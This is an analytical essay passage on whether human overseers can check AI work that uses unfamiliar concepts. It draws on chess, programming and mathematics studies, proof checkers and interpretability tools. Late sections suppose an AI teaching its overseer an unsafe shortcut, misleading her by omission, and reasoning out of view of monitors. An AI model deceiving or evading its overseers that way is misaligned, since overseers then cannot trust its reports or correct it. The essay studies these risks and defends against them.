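The argument can also be partly right, because an AI's work may be familiar in some places and not in others. Suppose a trained reviewer is M times as fast as an untrained one on familiar work and no faster on the rest. If a share u of the work is unfamiliar, her multiplier over all of it is

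1 / ((1 − u)/M + u)

With M = 3, the multiplier is 2.5 when a tenth of the work is unfamiliar, 2 when a quarter is, and 1.5 when half is. It falls because the expert spends a growing share of her time on the parts where her training doesn't help.

This formula assumes that a beginner can reach the required accuracy by reading slowly enough. That may be false if a concept is too large for anyone to hold in mind, in which case neither the expert nor the beginner could meet the standard at any speed. Both would then have an oversight capacity of zero, which is worse than a multiplier of 1.

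### Programs that break conventions

Experts' small advantage on random chess positions supports the first premise, but those positions make no sense as chess, whereas an AI's code would presumably work even if its form were strange. Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich tested something closer to this in the 1980s. They proposed that expert programmers know many plans, which are standard code fragments such as a loop that keeps a running total. These plans are much like a chess master's templates. They also proposed that experts know conventions for using plans, such as giving a variable a name that reflects its function.

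In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) compared programs that followed these conventions with versions that broke them. Both versions ran, and in most cases they computed the same values. One program, for example, limited prison sentences to 99 years. The conventional version used "if" to change any sentence over 99 years to 99. The other used "while", which programmers normally keep for steps that may need repeating, although this step never does.

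Novice and advanced programmers saw programs with a line missing and filled in the line they thought fitted best, without being told what the programs were for. The programs came in conventional and unconventional versions. Overall, the advanced programmers got 61% of the lines right and the novices 48%. The advanced group did clearly better on the conventional versions, but the groups did not differ significantly on the unconventional ones. If the advanced group had no lead at all on the unconventional versions, and each group saw equal numbers of both, its lead on the conventional ones was about 26 percentage points.

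Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* also reports that the experts tended to mistakenly give the conventional answer when the program was unconventional. A reviewer who makes this mistake checks the program she expects instead of the one she has. In a second experiment, experts saw whole programs three times and tried to recall them word for word. They remembered more of the important lines, and sooner, when the program was conventional.

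In an earlier experiment, reported in *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1982) found that experts could cope with a conflict between conventions, but that it slowed them down. They used a program that printed the square roots of ten numbers, with one line missing. The program contained a check that made negative numbers positive, which suggested that the missing line should read in a number from the user. A second version kept this check but first set the number to 0, which suggested that the line should calculate the number instead. Novices were less likely to read in a number with this version, but experienced programmers mostly did so with both because they gave more weight to the check.

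The experienced programmers were faster than the novices on the ordinary version, but significantly slower on the conflicting one. They had apparently noticed a conflict that the novices missed, and needed time to resolve it. An expert can therefore lose much of her multiplier on unconventional code even if she still understands it better than a beginner.

These were short programs, and filling in a line is a different task from finding a fault. The patterns may also be specific to one programming language. In 1988 Gilmore and Green highlighted the plans in programs for experienced programmers. The highlighting helped Pascal programmers with tasks that involved the plans, but did not help BASIC programmers with any task. The BASIC programmers may have relied on other patterns.

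The first premise is therefore well supported for quick recognition, but less so for slow reasoning. An expert who recognises nothing in a piece of code can still trace its steps, search for where it uses a file, and design a test. A beginner can too, though probably less well. No experiment has measured how much of an expert's lead in finding faults remains when she has to rely on slow reasoning.

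### How far AI concepts depart from human ones

AlphaZero is a useful test of the second premise because it had no human games to copy. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in its network using probes, simple models trained to predict from a network's internal activity whether a concept applies to a position. They found many concepts that human players use, such as king safety. People and AlphaZero seem to have arrived at some of the same concepts because both had to solve the problems of chess.

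But a probe can find only concepts researchers already know to look for. Many successful probes show that human and machine concepts overlap, but they provide little evidence about how many of the machine's concepts humans lack. A network can also contain information about a concept without using it to choose a move.

Language models are more likely than AlphaZero to share human concepts, since they learn from human text. Programmers describe today's AI code as clean and conventional, which counts against the second premise for now. But developers also train models on tasks with automatically checked results, where an odd method that works can earn as much reward as a familiar one. Models could move away from human methods as developers do more of this training.

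Even concepts learned from human text can differ from people's. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and people group everyday things. The models' broad categories resembled people's, but the models captured finer distinctions less well, such as how typical a robin is as a bird. The models seemed to favour compact categories, while people kept detail that made theirs less compact. These differences do not show that the models have categories people could not learn.

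Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of a larger difference within a single network. The network has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes on its activity at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. For well-defined concepts, the most accurate kind of probe was right about 80 to 85% of the time in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%, and guessing would give about 50%.

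Lomasov and colleagues conclude that a network's thinking becomes less human as its ability grows. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they compared layers of one network, not stronger networks with weaker ones. The early layers are close to the raw description of the board, so a probe may detect where the pawns are even if the network has no human-like concept of pawns. The later layers have to produce an evaluation of a move and may drop information they no longer need, so a human concept could disappear without a machine-only one replacing it.

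They also tested the network on 240 positions from Chess960. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate there, by an average of 8 percentage points for the best method. The network's play fell from grandmaster level to nearer amateur level. The network seems to depend on familiar patterns too, so an AI may sometimes do badly at work that is unfamiliar to its overseer.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that machines which surpass human ability will have skills people lack, even though models converged on human concepts as they approached that ability. They are probably right that some gap between human and machine concepts will remain, but oversight depends more on how large the gap is and whether it affects the parts of the work that an overseer has to judge. For example, an AI could find a program by a method nobody understands and still write it in ordinary code.

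### Checking without comprehension

The fourth premise is too strong, because people can confirm some results without understanding how anyone found them. If an AI reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone with a calculator can check it. People can also test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers.

Tests cover only a small part of what a program can do. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A million tests would leave nearly all of them untried, and could miss a fault that affects only a few.

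A proof checker can cover every case at once. It is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Someone writes down precisely what a program should do, an AI supplies a proof that the program does it, and the checker accepts or rejects the proof. Even if the proof is a million lines long and full of concepts humans lack, the overseer does not need to understand it, provided she trusts the checker and the assumptions the proof starts from.

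But she does need to understand the specification, the statement of what the program should do. Suppose she asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker would rightly accept the proof. She also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Similarly, a program that deletes temporary files could pass a test that none remain, even though it deleted one that another part of the software still needed.

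Proof checking therefore reduces how much an overseer has to understand, though she still has to understand the specification. The reduction can be large, because a specification is often far shorter than the program and its proof. Her expertise can also remain useful when the program's methods are unfamiliar, because she can still apply her knowledge of what users need.

The saving is smaller when nobody can state the goal precisely. An engineer can specify sorting in two lines, but she would struggle to specify that a design suits a project or that a research plan is wise. If an AI writes the specification using concepts she doesn't have, the checker can confirm that the program meets the specification, but she can't tell whether the specification describes what she wanted.

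### Judging an AI's reasons

An overseer who can't check an AI's work directly might instead judge the reasons the AI gives for it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this fails when the two minds are too unequal. Theories of legitimate authority assume that people can roughly follow the thinking of those who govern them. For example, the philosopher John Rawls held that governments must be able to justify their power with reasons that all citizens can assess. Overseers can't assess an AI's real reasons if they can't understand them.

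The AI could offer a simpler explanation, but a plausible explanation may leave out what drove the decision. The overseer would find the omission hardest to notice if it involved a concept only the AI has, because she would not know what to ask about.

People already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A legislature can let a central bank set interest rates because it can monitor the bank's performance and take the power back. Rost accepts that such arrangements work when the difference in ability is limited. With a far more capable AI, the relationship could reverse, because the AI would understand its overseers much better than they understood it.

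People can also judge whether to trust an authority by its record. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. They don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its results independently. This works well for Go, where everyone can see who won, but less well for software, where flaws can stay hidden. Even if every disaster were visible at once, after 1,000 changes without one we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 changes cause disasters.

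Rost considers a superintelligence that holds political power, which is a much more extreme case than a coding agent whose work a reviewer can reject. An overseer who can't judge an AI's reasons can still reject its work, as the OCaml maintainers did. But if she rejects everything she doesn't understand, she gives up whatever the AI could do better than people.

Rost also argues that safeguards which normally back one another up could fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee. Suppose a reviewer, an auditor and a manager can each stop a release, and each has an independent 80% chance of catching a fault. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if catching the fault depends on a concept that none of them has, all three are likely to miss it.

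## Teaching people the concepts of a stronger AI

If an overseer lacks a concept that an AI uses, someone could try to teach it to her. The most direct test comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internals for concepts that human games lack, turned them into puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four of the world's strongest players. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

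### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues mostly used a layer that produces 16,384 numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this layer, represented by a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

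To find v, they started from positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one continuation to another, and assumed that some concept explained the preference. They compared the network's activity at each step t of the preferred line, z⁺, with its activity at the same step of the rejected line, z⁻. They then looked for weights that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t, with ‖v‖₁ as small as possible

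Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, so the direction leaves out whatever the concept does not need. (A list of zeros also satisfies the inequality, so in practice the method has to exclude it.)

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 6, 1) on the preferred line and (3, 2, 1) on the rejected one. The method would put all its weight on the second number, because that separates the two lines most for a given total weight. Many directions could fit a single comparison, so the researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different moves. When AlphaZero seemed to choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

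The researchers first tested the method on concepts people already know. For strategic themes from a standard set of chess exercises, the directions gave the right ordering on 92% of new examples. Strengthening such a direction inside the network also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on the same theme, so the network seems to use these directions when it chooses a move.

### Choosing which concepts to teach

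Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find more advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which is a large gap at that level. They then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its move probabilities and the final version's, then tested it on the rest. Students trained on the concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

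The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

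The novelty score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them. A concept could score as novel even if human players understand it, because they might rarely reach positions where they can use it.

### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in each puzzle, then studied those puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The study does not link the scores to names. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles.

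| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster moved it to e3, the natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has spent one extra move, so the position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

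This small difference leaves Black's king more exposed after castling and gives White's advancing pawns a target. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a terrible trade. White then simply brings more pieces into play and has the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn were still on h7.

After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained why it worked. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept, but then solved two of the four new ones.

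Provoking a pawn into a weak position is an old idea in chess, but AlphaZero combined it with the queen sacrifice in an unusual way. Schut and colleagues suggest that players learn general rules, such as getting the king to safety early, that affect which ideas they consider in a position. AlphaZero learned no such rules from people, and it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. Much of what the grandmasters learned may therefore have been when to apply ideas they already had.

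### Why the players may have improved

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards, an increase of 21 percentage points. If the puzzle results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 39 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because puzzles on the same concept are related and only four people took part. All four players improved, though Player 4 did so by only one puzzle. If the training had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve one time in sixteen.

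The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. There is no way to tell, because no control group of grandmasters solved both sets without studying AlphaZero's solutions in between. The researchers had a control only for their student networks, which they compared with networks trained on random positions.

The players could also have improved by learning what kind of answer to expect instead of learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero rejected the natural move, a grandmaster might start looking for unusual moves. Practice on puzzles from unrelated concepts would show how much of the improvement came from this.

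An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is an imperfect sign of understanding. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle about gaining space but missed a key part of the plan behind it, and later gave a wrong answer on the same concept. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so some may have learned more than their scores show.

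Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection, that grandmasters often notice a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss an important move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, they would have to calculate as far as the queen sacrifice to see why the pawn on h6 matters. On this view, they already had AlphaZero's concept but lacked its calculating power.

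Limited calculating power explains the low initial scores better than it explains the improvement, since a few dozen puzzles are unlikely to make a world champion much better at calculating. But the solutions may have shown the players which moves were worth calculating, which is much of what a concept provides. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting grandmasters who haven't had the training use a chess program to check any line they choose. If they lack only calculating power, they should then find most of AlphaZero's moves, but if they lack the concept, they may never think to check those moves.

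The later journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), calls the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept. That seems fair. The result makes it likely that top experts can learn some of a stronger AI's concepts from a few examples. But the researchers had picked concepts that another AI could learn, so the study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

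### Solving puzzles and catching errors

An overseer also has to notice when the AI is wrong. In these puzzles AlphaZero's move was always the right answer, so a player who had learned only to agree with AlphaZero would have scored perfectly.

Suppose a grandmaster reviews unusual moves, some sound and some mistaken. Before training, she rejects 80% of the mistakes and 50% of the sound moves (these and the later percentages are invented), which gives a d′ of 0.84. If she learns the concept, she might still reject 80% of the mistakes but only 20% of the sound moves, which would double her d′ to 1.68. If she only comes to trust AlphaZero more, she might reject 50% of the mistakes and 20% of the sound moves, and her d′ would still be 0.84. A test using only sound moves would show the same improvement in both cases.

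A better test would include mistaken moves, perhaps from earlier versions of AlphaZero. It should also time the players, since a multiplier depends on both how much they can review and how accurately they review it.

### What happened to professional Go

Go provides evidence on a larger scale, because professional players across the game began studying with programs stronger than any human. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move by comparing the player's chances of winning after it with the chances after the move a superhuman program would have made.

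Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and the quality of these new moves improved. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, summarising the study, attributes about 40% of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised from an AI and the other 60% to moves that differed from the AI's choice. The players therefore seem to have done more than copy.

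The study cannot prove that AI caused the change, since other things about professional Go changed over the same years. A program judged the moves, so it would have rated players more highly if they adopted a preference that programs share, even a mistaken one. Learning from a program is also unusually easy in Go, because a player can immediately check any position, while overseers of AI-written software get much slower feedback.

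### How long it takes to understand an AI's proof

Mathematicians face a harder version of the grandmasters' task, because AI has started to prove theorems that nobody had been able to prove. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet.

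One of them was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Thirteen days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had already made sense of it. The proof introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, one of the mathematicians working through it, called it a synthesis of well-known ideas. It relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered.

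The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much less familiar. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Here, a code is a way of writing down a solution so that a few spot checks can verify it. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it.

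The contrast fits the idea that experts lose much of their advantage when material no longer matches the patterns they know. But Moshkovitz was describing her first evening with the paper, so her comments do not show how long the proof would take to understand. Bad writing may also have caused her as much trouble as the new construction.

Experts were fairly quick to understand an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no questions about random data. The company Physical Superintelligence announced the proof in early November 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that by 8 November experts had gone through and understood the proof, and Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had written an exposition for other readers. The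 company had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks earlier, so some of these experts may have had more than a few days to study it.

Few people seem to have understood the proof by then. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) names two others who examined the proof or its formal version, and notes that the four people who wrote the exposition had already proved a special case. Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof and no longer considered himself an expert on it. Understanding an AI's work may therefore depend on a few people who have recently worked on almost the same problem.

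Once those people understand it, they can make it easier for everyone else. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did this with a fast method for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that AI produced all the main ideas and that they then checked, simplified and clarified the result. Similarly, one overseer with the right expertise could work out an unfamiliar method that an AI often uses and write a short guide for the others, much as one expert's knowledge of chick sexing was summarized on a single sheet.

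The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November, will be much harder to condense. He used Anthropic's models to produce it, and it runs to 17.4 million lines for the proof checker Lean. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers exceeded 250,000 pages and that he called it unreadable. At five minutes a page, which is fast for mathematics, one person would need about ten working years to read it. A fivefold multiplier would still leave about two years of reading. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians will probably need years to explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

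Checking the proof was much faster. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that it had passed Lean's checks by the next day, whereas mathematicians usually need months to verify a major proof. Mathematicians can now take their time understanding this proof because they already know it is correct. An overseer often cannot put off understanding a piece of work, because she has to understand it to find out whether it is correct.

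The number of new results adds to the difficulty. If each of the 370 results in OpenAI's October release took four specialists three weeks to understand, understanding them all would take about 90 person-years. The world has enough mathematicians for that, but only a few specialise in any one of these problems, and AI companies have kept releasing new proofs.

### New words for an AI's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people would understand AI more easily if they had words for its concepts. Chess players say "fork" or "pin" instead of describing the arrangement of pieces every time, and they can combine such words to discuss more complicated ideas. A new word can also remind people that a machine's concept differs from the human one it resembles.

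A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only those words' embeddings, using examples of responses that did or did not fit the intended meaning. They made words for a required response length and for variety among responses, and using these words in prompts changed the model's output as intended.

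Another invented word stands for the model's own standard for a good response. People can use the word in a prompt and study the responses to learn what that standard is. If the responses were confident and well organised but often wrong, a reviewer would learn that the model's standard differs from hers, and could stop treating a confident tone as a sign of quality.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), asked models to explain in ordinary language what such new words meant to them. The researchers tested each explanation by substituting it for the new word in a prompt and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations worked though their wording seemed unrelated to the concept, so a description that works for the model may still mean little to a person.

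These experiments mainly test whether a word controls a model, which is different from teaching a person. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. In chunking terms, a new word gives an overseer a short label, but she still needs many examples before the label brings a pattern to mind. The word may be most useful for collecting those examples, since she can use it to ask the model for as many as she likes.

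### Models that teach their users

An AI could also do the teaching itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a language model should hold a long conversation with its user, work out what she knows and where she is confused, and adapt its explanations to match. They imagine a chess tutor that names one of AlphaZero's concepts, sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and answers questions as the player improves. The four grandmasters had only a fixed set of solutions to study, whereas a tutor could also have shown them why their own moves were worse.

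Moshkovitz did something similar when she asked OpenAI's Astra to state precisely what one part of the Unique Games proof achieved. Astra answered by combining claims from all over the paper, so she didn't have to find them and hold them in mind together. She could also compare the answer with the proof.

Kim and colleagues present their tutor as a hypothetical example and expect such teaching to be hard to evaluate. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so each person gets a different one, and researchers cannot easily isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as stand-in learners for some tests, and measuring whether people get better at a real task, such as finding faults in a model. For overseers, that task should include finding faults the tutor never mentioned.

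### Learning from the system under oversight

Teaching becomes risky when an overseer learns from the same AI she has to check. Suppose a coding agent teaches her that an odd way of handling passwords is a safe and efficient shortcut, and she practises until she can recognise and approve it at a glance. If the shortcut is unsafe, the training has made her faster at approving a fault. This could happen even if the AI isn't deceptive, since it could teach her its own mistake.

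An AI could also mislead her by leaving things out. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that methods that inspect the model directly may be better for high-stakes uses. They suggest combining the two, with researchers altering parts of a model while it explains what it is doing. If its explanation does not match the effect of the change, the researchers have reason to distrust the explanation.

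The AlphaZero study avoided some of this risk because AlphaZero did not choose what to teach. The researchers extracted the concepts themselves, and the players could test each idea by playing out the moves. A team that oversees a coding agent could take similar precautions by using a different model as the tutor, confirming each lesson with tests or a human specialist, and then planting faults that break the lesson's rule to see whether reviewers still notice them.

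### Translating a model's internal activity

Researchers can try to translate what happens inside a model into words overseers already know, instead of teaching overseers the model's concepts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards tools with more immediate uses in safety. The team has found translation into text tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

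One reason for this work is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so an overseer who reads only what the model writes could miss an important step in its reasoning.

One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each internal number changed slightly. Averaging these tables over many pieces of text gives a fixed rule for turning a layer's activity into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar patterns of activity, computes a separate table for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a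 model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though they describe the work as preliminary.

Translation takes the overseer much less effort than training, because she doesn't need weeks of practice. Software can also translate far more activity than she could study. If a model's activity suggested "hide" or "fake" while the model was writing a report, a monitor could flag the report for her to read closely.

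But a translation may lack an exact word for an agent's concept. If the agent counts a file as unused when a person would not, the closest word may still be "unused", and the reviewer would have no reason to question it. A concept with no close equivalent could appear as a string of unrelated words, which she might dismiss as noise. She would have to learn such a concept from examples, as the grandmasters did, before she could recognise it in a translation.
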